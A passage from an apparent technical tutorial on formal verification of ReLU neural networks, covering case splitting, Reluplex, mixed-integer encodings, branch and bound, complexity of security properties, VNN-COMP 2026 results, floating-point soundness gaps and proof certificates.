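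safeNLP is a cleaner test, because its networks have only one hidden layer. The ranges l and u are then exact, and the best slopes give the same bound as the linear programme. If SuperSimple's search for slopes came close to the optimum, most of the 257 proofs it missed are out of reach for any method that uses separate triangles. The tool n2v, which uses star sets and linear programming, also completed 161 proofs. Equal totals needn't mean the same tasks, but this is what one would expect if both tools had reached the same limit.

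Bounding alone therefore suits networks in which few ReLUs are unstable on the given set, and networks trained to have tight bounds. A smaller radius r reduces both kinds of loss, because more ReLUs become stable and the triangles around the others get smaller.

### Recognising a loose bound

When a lower bound is negative, the first input to check is the one that minimizes it. CROWN's formula for the example, 0.5 − x₁, is lowest at x₁ = 1. At (1, 0), the formula gives −0.5 but the network's actual margin is 0.5, so this input is not a counterexample. The property could still fail at some other input.

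Comparing methods also helps show whether a bound is loose. If a better method gives a higher bound, the earlier bound was loose, although even the improved bound may stay below zero. In the two-class network at radius 1, better methods raise the bound above zero. At radius 1.3, no sound method can give a bound above −0.1, because the counterexample at (1.3, 0) has that margin.

If no ReLU is unstable on P(x), the network is linear there and CROWN's bound on the difference between two scores is exact. If that bound is negative, the input that attains it is a real counterexample.

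## Deciding exactly by splitting into cases

A complete verifier gets rid of unstable ReLUs by dividing P(x) into cases. It picks an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, and considers two possibilities:

- the ReLU is on, so z ≥ 0 and y = z
- the ReLU is off, so z ≤ 0 and y = 0

Each case covers fewer inputs and has fewer unstable ReLUs. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed as on or off, a solver can find the exact smallest margin by linear programming. Bollig's translation of a ReLU into logic joins the same two possibilities with "or".

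A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so solving one linear programme per pattern is infeasible for most networks. Complete verifiers are practical only because a bound on the network's output often settles a case long before every ReLU has been fixed as on or off.

### A tree with three leaves

For the two-class network at radius 1, the triangles gave a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which decides nothing. Splitting the first ReLU and then, where necessary, the second produces this tree:

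```
no ReLU split:  margin ≥ −0.5            undecided
├─ first ReLU off:  margin ≥ 0.5         proved
└─ first ReLU on:  margin ≥ −0.5         undecided
   ├─ second ReLU off:  margin ≥ 0.5     proved
   └─ second ReLU on:  margin ≥ 0.5      proved
```

If the first ReLU is off, B's score is y₂, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. This settles the case even though the second ReLU is still unstable.

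If the first ReLU is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second still has the upper line (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so the bound is

B ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1

This reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the bound on the margin stays at −0.5. Splitting the second ReLU removes the remaining error. B equals x₁ + x₂ when that ReLU is off and 2x₁ when it is on, so B is at most 2 in both cases.

The three leaves together cover the whole square, so the property is true. Trying every pattern would have taken four linear programmes instead of three cases. The saving grows quickly in larger networks, since settling one case with 20 ReLUs still unstable can replace checking about a million patterns.

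At radius 1.3, where the property is false, the search can stop before the first split. The initial bound is lowest at x₁ = 1.3, and running the network at (1.3, 0) gives an actual margin of −0.1.

The order of the splits matters because splitting a ReLU that barely affects the margin doubles the number of cases and leaves both bounds about as loose as before.

### Reluplex and satisfiability solving

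Pulina and Tacchella built the first formal verifier for neural networks. It translated a network into formulas for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. According to Urban and Miné, the first experiment used a network with three hidden neurons, and a follow-up used networks with at most 20. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, and applied it to the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu.

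Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, and keeps a value for every variable while some constraints are still violated. For the two-class network, the query asks for a point in the square with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5. The search might begin as follows:

1. Ignore the ReLUs and satisfy only the linear constraints. One solution is x = (0, 0), z₁ = z₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 1.25.
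2. The first ReLU is now wrong, because an input of 0 should give an output of 0. Raise z₁ to 1.25 to match y₁. This requires a new x, such as (1, 0.25).
3. At this x, z₂ is 0.75 but y₂ is still 1.25. Lower y₂ to 0.75. The total must stay at 2.5, so y₁ rises to 1.75, and the first ReLU is wrong again.
4. Once the same ReLU has needed too many repairs, split it into on and off.

In a larger network, many ReLUs never reach step 4. Even so, Reluplex needed several hours for the ACAS Xu properties and more than two days for one of them. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds each, although they also ran on much faster hardware.

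SAT solvers, which handle purely logical formulas, also use a technique called clause learning. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. CaDiCaL chooses which ReLUs are on or off, and Marabou checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If there is no solution, PICID analyses Marabou's proof to find which choices the contradiction depends on.

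Suppose CaDiCaL has chosen "first on, second off" in the two-class network. This pattern can't produce a counterexample, because y₂ is 0 and y₁ is at most 2, so their sum can't reach 2.5. The same is true if the first ReLU is off, so PICID can record a clause requiring the second ReLU to be on in every counterexample, and skip "first off, second off". In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, a clause about two of them rules out a quarter of all patterns.

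Isac and colleagues point out that most neural network verifiers either mix the logical and arithmetic parts completely or pass very little information between them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth at VNN-COMP 2026, is an exception, and it also learns clauses.

### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

A second way to make a verifier complete is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser, such as Gurobi, that accepts variables restricted to 0 and 1. In a common encoding, which Urban and Miné include in their review, each unstable ReLU gets one such variable, δ. If z lies between l and u, the constraints are

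y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. With δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. All the constraints are linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear programme. Stable ReLUs need no binary variable, because a single equation describes them.

The optimiser starts by letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating δ from the last two constraints then gives

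y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the upper side of the triangle. The encoding therefore starts from the same bound as the linear programme of the previous section. In the two-class network, that programme allowed the false solution x = (1, 0) with both ReLU outputs at 1.5. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so this solution requires δ = 0.75 for both ReLUs, as if each were three-quarters on. The optimiser picks one of these fractions and tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, which amounts to the same split as in the tree.

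Tighter values of l and u can improve this starting bound and reduce the number of binary variables. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes l and u with α-CROWN and passes the resulting mixed-integer programme to Gurobi.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

On larger networks, solving even one linear programme per case takes too long. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 used branch and bound, which splits the problem into a tree of cases, with bound propagation instead of a linear programme in each case. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases at once. The bound for a single case may be looser than one from a linear programme, but the tool can process far more cases in the same time.

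It is less obvious how bound propagation should use the condition that defines a case. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1, the minimum is 0. If the ReLU is off, the function becomes −x/2. Its lowest value on the whole range is −0.5, at x = 1, but this point is outside the case, which requires x ≤ 0. With a single input, the tool could shorten the range to −1 ≤ x ≤ 0. For a ReLU deep inside a network, the condition concerns a hidden value, and usually no simple change to the input ranges expresses it.

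The β-CROWN algorithm handles such conditions with multipliers. In the "off" case, it adds βx to the function, where β is zero or positive. Because x ≤ 0 throughout the case, the added term is never positive, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the original function. The sum is

−x/2 + βx

At β = ½ it is zero everywhere, which gives the exact minimum. Every other β ≥ 0 gives a valid but weaker bound, so the tool can adjust β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent.

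α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes. These are additional linear inequalities that hold for every real counterexample but exclude some of the false solutions that the relaxation allows. The joint constraint from the previous section, y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, is one. With it, the bound for the two-class network is 0.5 before any split. A component called BICCOS derives cutting planes from cases that the search has already settled. If no counterexample has ReLU 3 on and ReLU 17 off, for instance, then δ₃ + (1 − δ₁₇) ≤ 1 holds for all of them. This is the same information as a learned clause, in a form that bound propagation can use.

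Another addition, Clip-and-Verify, discards inputs that a bound has already proved safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of the method. In the two-class network, CROWN's initial bound on the margin is 0.5 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is less than 0.5, so any counterexample must lie in the strip where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1. On this strip, each z lies between −0.5 and 2, so the triangles are smaller and the new bound is 0.1, which proves the property without any split. For networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, the team reports that the method cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

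### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also cut up P(x) directly. For the two-class network, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, and the triangles prove a positive margin on each:

| Range of x₁ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.17 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |

Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For a 784-pixel image, halving every pixel's range just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, and CORA splits both at once.

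Splitting ReLUs has the theoretical advantage that it always ends, after at most 2ⁿ cases, while splitting inputs may never end. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the boxes around the point where it occurs can keep shrinking without the bound ever becoming positive, unless the search happens to test that point.

Functions such as the sigmoid have no on and off states. α,β-CROWN splits the function's input range in two and draws new bounding lines over each part. The lines fit better after every split but never become exact, so the 2ⁿ limit on the number of cases doesn't apply.

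### Encoding a logical formula as a network

Verification of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, because the on/off pattern at the counterexample is such a proof, and a computer can check it by solving a linear programme. Verification is the problem of deciding whether there is no counterexample, so it is in co-NP, the class in which every "no" has such a proof. "Complete" means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

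The hardness proof, like the one for attacks, turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a construction with one input per logical variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

1. For each variable a, with input x_a, compute how true a is and how true "not a" is:

   a: 2ReLU(x_a − ½) − 2ReLU(x_a − 1)

   not a: 2ReLU(½ − x_a) − 2ReLU(−x_a)

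Both values lie between 0 and 1, and at least one of them is always zero. For each condition, such as "a or b or not c", the network adds up its three values to get s, and caps the sum at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). It then adds up the results for all m conditions.

If every input is 0 or 1, the network outputs the number of conditions that are true. For example, if the conditions are "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", both are true at (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 0), so the network outputs 2.

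Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than rounding them would. For example, at (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), a is 0.6, b is 0.2, and c, "not a" and "not b" are all zero, so the output is 0.8. Rounding the inputs gives (1, 1, 0), where one condition is true and the output is 1.

The output can therefore reach m only if some assignment makes all m conditions true. The specification "the output is always below m" holds exactly when the formula has no solution. For n variables, the network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, so verification is at least as hard as showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

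This is again a worst-case result. At VNN-COMP 2026, four tools settled all 100 tasks of the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose formulas have up to 100 variables. Formulas of this size are easy for SAT solvers too.

### Properties that are as hard as robustness, or harder

Wurm sorts security properties by difficulty according to the quantifiers in their definitions. A property defined using only "for every input" or "for every pair of inputs" is in co-NP for a ReLU network. Robustness, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, which requires that swapping a protected feature never changes the label, are all of this kind and are co-NP-complete.

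The proof for monotonicity reuses the formula network. Let M be its output, and let g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If the formula has no solution, g is zero everywhere, and if it has one, g reaches 1. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and define a new network

ReLU(g − t)

If g is always zero, the output is zero for every t, but wherever g is positive, the output falls as t rises from 0. So the output never falls as t rises if and only if the formula has no solution, which makes checking monotonicity as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. In practice, a robustness verifier can also check monotonicity and fairness once someone has written software to translate the query, though the running times can be very different.

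Detecting a backdoor trigger is harder because its definition combines two different quantifiers: there must be one patch that produces the attacker's label on every input. Checking a single patch against every input is already a verification problem, and there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible 3-by-3 patches with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Wurm proves that trigger detection is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose first level contains NP and co-NP. Therefore, no method can solve it with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

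Wurm's proof requires the patch values to come from a finite list. It fails if they can be any real numbers, because the attacker can then set an input to ½, where a and "not a" are both zero, so the input stands for neither true nor false. Whether trigger detection is equally hard for such patches is still open.

Uncertain weights cause a different kind of difficulty because they make the query nonlinear. With fixed weights, every equation is linear, since the unknown inputs are multiplied only by known numbers. If an attacker or a hardware fault can change the weights as well, the equations contain products of two unknowns. Wurm shows that finding a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. This result holds even for networks without activation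 functions, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed, and even when each weight can vary only slightly. Polynomial systems may also have only irrational solutions, such as √2, whereas a linear query that has a solution always has a rational one.

### What the tools settled in 2026

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The designers of each benchmark chose the time limits, which were 20 seconds per task for safeNLP, 100 seconds for several image benchmarks and 480 seconds for traffic signs. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The eight best tools all used the machine type with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

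A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The best tool on each benchmark then gets a score of 100, and the others get proportional scores.

| Place | Tool | Score | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
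| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |

Bright settled more tasks than NNV or CORA but scored lower, partly because it entered only 11 benchmarks and each benchmark counts equally. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues list seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks for that year.

The runner-up was a new tool, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted and the AI wrote the program. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". nnenum, a verifier from the same university, finished eleventh.

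Vibecheck settled 56 fewer tasks than α,β-CROWN. Most of the difference comes from traffic signs (22 against 36), vision transformers (111 against 123) and NN4Sys (184 against 194). α,β-CROWN builds on research that began with CROWN in 2018, and most of the methods Vibecheck combines come from similar published papers. Vibecheck's result is therefore stronger evidence that an AI agent can implement and tune known verification methods than that it can invent better ones. The result is still remarkable for two months of work, since until recently a competitive verifier required years of specialist programming.

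α,β-CROWN left 209 tasks without a correct answer, including one that it got wrong:

| Benchmark | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 |
| CORA | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 23 |
| Networks trained for proof | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 9 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 6 |
| Four others | 1 each |

The designers made several of these benchmarks difficult on purpose. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN could verify without splitting. The benchmark of networks trained for proof includes 18 tasks that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. A success rate of 80% on CIFAR-100 therefore probably understates how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images.

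Some of the vision-transformer tasks may not be open, because another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and no other tool found a counterexample. But the designers had removed nearly all tasks with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, so its perfect score on transformers needs independent confirmation.

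### Why parameter counts are a poor guide

The networks that α,β-CROWN verified completely included the largest in the competition. The table lists some of the benchmarks in order of network size, smallest first.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
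| CORA | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

As with bounding alone, the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the number of parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks change only a few pixels, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. Verifiers also had an average of 20 minutes per VGGNet16 task, compared with 100 seconds per transformer task. The transformers contain softmax functions and products of computed values, which a verifier can't reduce to on and off cases.

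Difficulty varies with the radius even for a single network. With plain triangle bounds, the two-class network needs two splits at radius 1 but none at radius 0.8.

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also differ in difficulty. The Relusplitter benchmark takes an existing network and rewrites it so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing any output. One identity that makes this possible is

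z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c

The equation holds for all z and c. If a ReLU is always on, its output is z, and the right-hand side replaces it with two ReLUs. Both are unstable whenever c lies strictly inside the range of z. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 Relusplitter tasks, which include some of the original networks, but PyRAT settled only 94 and Bright 82.

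## Checking the verdict

A verifier can return a wrong answer even if its method is sound in theory, because its code may contain bugs and computers round numbers. Sat and unsat verdicts need different checks.

### Rerunning a counterexample

A sat verdict comes with an input, so checking it takes one run of the network. The verdict is correct if the input lies in the perturbation set and the output violates the property, regardless of how the tool found the input.

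The run should use the deployed model, with its own software, hardware and number format, because the verifier checked a converted file. The system must also be able to receive the input. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 0.5003 must be rounded to 128/255, about 0.502, before the test. If the rounded input no longer violates the property, the original counterexample still refutes the property as written, but it can't occur in that system.

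Checking gets harder when a counterexample lies very close to the limits. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the query's conditions by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the question, because a property can be true on the original set and false on a slightly larger one. For the two-class network at radius 1.24996, the smallest margin is 0.00008, so the property is true and a verifier can prove it. The point (1.25, 0), where A and B tie, lies 0.00004 outside the set. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have had to accept both the verifier's proof and another tool's claim that this point is a counterexample.

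In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU and sorted the results as follows:

| Input | Output computed by ONNX Runtime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the set | Violates the property | Correct, and refutes any tool that answered unsat |
| Inside the set | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but refutes nobody |
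| Outside the set | Any | Rejected |

The new rule rejects (1.25, 0). A tool could instead submit (1.24996, 0), where B scores 2.49992 and misses the tie by 0.00008. That tool and the one that proved the property would both get full points, even though their answers contradict each other, but the organisers no longer treat such a near miss as a refutation. This is reasonable for scoring, since tools shouldn't lose 150 points over a rounding difference. For an engineer, a near miss is a warning that the margin is almost zero.

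The exact input check also catches a small rounding mistake in a tool's code. The 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If a pixel's upper limit is 0.1 and a tool sets the pixel to this rounded value, the input is outside the allowed set, so the tool has to round towards the inside of the set.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds too, so a borderline counterexample may pass in one version and fail in another. Using a single version makes the competition's results repeatable, but other software may still give a different result.

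### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Nobody can check an unsat verdict by running the network, because the verdict covers infinitely many inputs. It also usually applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate.

Most machine-learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. These keep 24 significant binary digits, so they can represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits and gets rounded back to 2²⁴. As a result,

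(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0 in 32-bit arithmetic

The same sum gives 1 in real arithmetic and in 64-bit arithmetic. It even gives 1 in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 last. The order matters in networks because each neuron adds many products, and different software and hardware may add them in different orders.

Suppose a network adds 2²⁴ to its input x in one layer and subtracts it in the next. In real arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier could correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x lies between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the output is 0 for every such x, so the proved property is false for the program that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this kind of mismatch.

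Rounding is usually harmless when the proved margin is large. On the square of radius 1, the two-class network's margin is at least 0.5, and rounding in its few additions can change a 32-bit result by less than a millionth. The proof therefore also holds for the program, but it might not at a radius where the smallest margin is 0.0000001.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the problem on three image classifiers. The method under test relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change. If moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d, then x is robust within radius ε whenever

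margin at x > L·ε

For the two-class network with L2 distance, L is 2, so the margin of 2.5 at (0, 0) proves robustness at every radius below 1.25. The usual way of calculating L overestimates it for most networks, and the overestimate might be large enough to cover rounding errors too.

Even a formally verified certifier can issue false certificates. Murray tested one that Tobler and colleagues had verified. It calculates in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic had no rounding errors, but Murray still found certified inputs with a differently labelled input within the certified radius. Murray found these only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

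Murray then altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while the function it computes in real arithmetic barely changed. Its test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. For an altered classifier of small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. So rounding is mainly a concern when the network comes from an untrusted source. A real-arithmetic proof doesn't show whether a network has been altered in this way.

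### Verifying the program that runs

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers should either verify the actual program or prove that guarantees about the idealised network extend to it. Murray takes the second route. The new certifier keeps the constant L for real arithmetic, calculates a separate limit D on how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the ball, and in essence requires

margin at x > L·ε + D

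A single larger constant L could not replace D, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The certifier must also allow for rounding in its own calculations. Murray tracks the error in calculating L so that the computed value is never too low. The resulting program rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. It took milliseconds per input on a CPU. It lost few correct certificates except on the colour photographs, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss. On the same image classifiers, it ran more than ten times as fast as GPUPoly, a part of the verifier ERAN that also accounts for floating-point rounding. GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of these classifiers because of its rounding allowances.

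Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The method also covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU.

The more direct route is to write the network as an ordinary C program and give it to a general-purpose software verifier, which already models floating-point arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answer for every program in advance, from how they had built it or from exhaustive testing.

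One of the programs computes SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would therefore prove a property that the C program would violate.

On average, the software verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues also supplied explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh, in case missing definitions were the obstacle, but this hardly helped. Their benchmark became part of SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers, in 2026, and an earlier version had led to large improvements in most of the tools. Checking the exact program is still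 practical only for very small networks or with specialised methods such as Murray's.

### Errors in the verifiers

Bugs in verifiers also cause wrong verdicts. Competitions detect wrong verdicts mainly when tools disagree, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

Benchmarks with known answers help check verdicts. In SAT ReLU, 50 of the 100 underlying formulas have a solution, so the benchmark's designer knows which properties are false. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using such answers as ground truth in future competitions.

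Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safeNLP, the rest across 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All in SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in slanted digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
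| SobolBox | 2 | Both in image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine invalid counterexamples and false proofs, which matter very differently to a user. An invalid counterexample wastes some time, but the user can catch it by running the network on it once, whereas a false proof may go unnoticed until the system fails.

Agate's errors were probably mostly invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, and has since fixed it. The results fit this explanation, as Agate received credit for 254 proofs but no counterexamples.

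NeuralSAT's errors are harder to classify. α,β-CROWN's results show that 418 of the safeNLP properties are true and 662 are false. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the true ones, so at most 28 of its 86 errors on safeNLP involve true properties. At least 58 involve false properties, for which NeuralSAT either reported a proof or returned an invalid counterexample, but the published totals don't show which.

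The same reasoning makes ACT's 200 proofs on vision transformers more doubtful. On the slanted-digit benchmark, ACT correctly proved all 64 true properties, so its seven errors were all on false properties. If ACT claimed to have proved those false properties, it may have made the same mistake on the transformers.

A user can also test a verifier's bounds without a second tool by running the network on random inputs from P(x) and comparing every hidden value with the range the verifier computed for it. In the two-class network at radius 1, z₁ must stay between −2 and 2. If even one value falls outside its range by more than rounding can explain, the bounds are wrong. ACT includes a check of this kind, but it evidently misses some errors.

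### A certificate for one case

A better way to check an unsat verdict is to have the verifier output its proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* explains that researchers prefer this to verifying the verifier because a mature verifier is a large program that would be close to infeasible to prove correct. A program that only checks finished proofs can be much simpler. Developers of general logic solvers adopted the same solution years ago.

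For ReLU networks, a proof can consist of the tree of cases plus a short calculation for each leaf. Take the leaf of the two-class tree where both ReLUs are on. B's score is then 2x₁, so a counterexample must satisfy

2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0

The perturbation set also requires x₁ ≤ 1. Multiply this inequality by 2 and add it to the first. The terms with x₁ cancel, which leaves

2.5 ≤ 2

This is false, so the leaf contains no counterexample. Its certificate is the pair of multipliers 1 and 2. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, so every leaf that linear programming can rule out has a certificate of this form.

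Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the checking procedure. Write every condition with the variables on the left and a number on the right. Here the conditions are −2x₁ ≤ −2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1. Then check three things:

1. No multiplier is negative.
2. After multiplying and adding, every variable cancels. Here −2x₁ + 2x₁ = 0.
3. The number on the right is negative. Here −2.5 + 2 = −0.5, so the sum says 0 ≤ −0.5.

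The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result. The verifier can find the multipliers with floating-point arithmetic or by guessing, because wrong multipliers fail the test.

The leaf where the first ReLU is on and the second is off works the same way. B's score there is x₁ + x₂, and adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 to the violation again gives 2.5 ≤ 2. In the leaf where the first ReLU is off, the second is still unstable, so the calculation uses the upper side of its triangle. The checker must also confirm the range the verifier used to draw the triangle. Such intermediate results are called lemmas, and each needs its own proof. Finally, the checker confirms that every split includes both the "on" and the "off" case, since a missing branch could contain a counterexample.

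### How large the proofs are

In large searches, the verifier derives and stores huge numbers of lemmas, many of which are not used at any leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove the unused ones by working backwards from each contradiction and keeping only the lemmas that the contradiction depends on.

They also remove lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose the original limit in the example had been x₁ ≤ 1.2 and a lemma had tightened it to x₁ ≤ 1. The proof would still reach a contradiction with the original limit, 2.5 ≤ 2.4, so it doesn't need the lemma.

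The table gives their averages for the verifier Marabou. A proof vector is one list of multipliers, for a leaf or a lemma.

| Benchmark | Proof vectors before | Proof vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Extra verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,000 | 53,000 | 66 s | 8 s | 11% |
| cersyve | 164,000 | 51,000 | 14 s | 3 s | 7% |
| CORA (subset) | 49,000 | 9,000 | 1,633 s | 266 s | 24% |
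| safeNLP | 55,000 | 10,000 | 6 s | 1 s | 2% |

Before minimisation, checking a CORA proof took longer on average than the 1,278 seconds Marabou took to find it. Marabou also ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing unused lemmas during the search eliminated these failures and raised the number of solved queries from 123 to 151.

Verification with proofs is still slow. Marabou had up to five hours per query in this experiment, while α,β-CROWN needed less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu task at VNN-COMP. The hardware differed, but much of the gap probably comes from α,β-CROWN's methods, many of which no proof format supports yet. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose first shrinking the network by merging neurons with similar ranges. The certificate would then contain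 a proof about the small network and a proof that its outputs enclose those of the original. They had not yet evaluated the idea.

### Checking the checker

The original checker for Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and had no formal guarantee of correctness. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in Imandra, a system that uses exact arithmetic and allows the same code to be run and proved correct. In their paper on PICID, a verifier that combines Marabou with a SAT solver, Isac and colleagues call this the only formally verified checker they know of for such proofs. The Imandra checker works only for small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use.

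PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, and an independent program called Carcara checks them. Carcara isn't formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID, uses exact arithmetic, and has many users outside neural network verification. It accepted over 99% of PICID's proofs. PICID returned one unsound result in the tests, and the proof for that result showed which steps could have caused the error.

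These certificates have gaps too. When PICID can't confirm a set of multipliers, it marks the step as a "hole", which another solver still has to prove. The proof also starts only after preprocessing has turned the network into equations, so a bug there could produce a valid proof about the wrong network. And because the equations describe real-number arithmetic, the certificate guards against rounding errors in the verifier but not in the deployed network.

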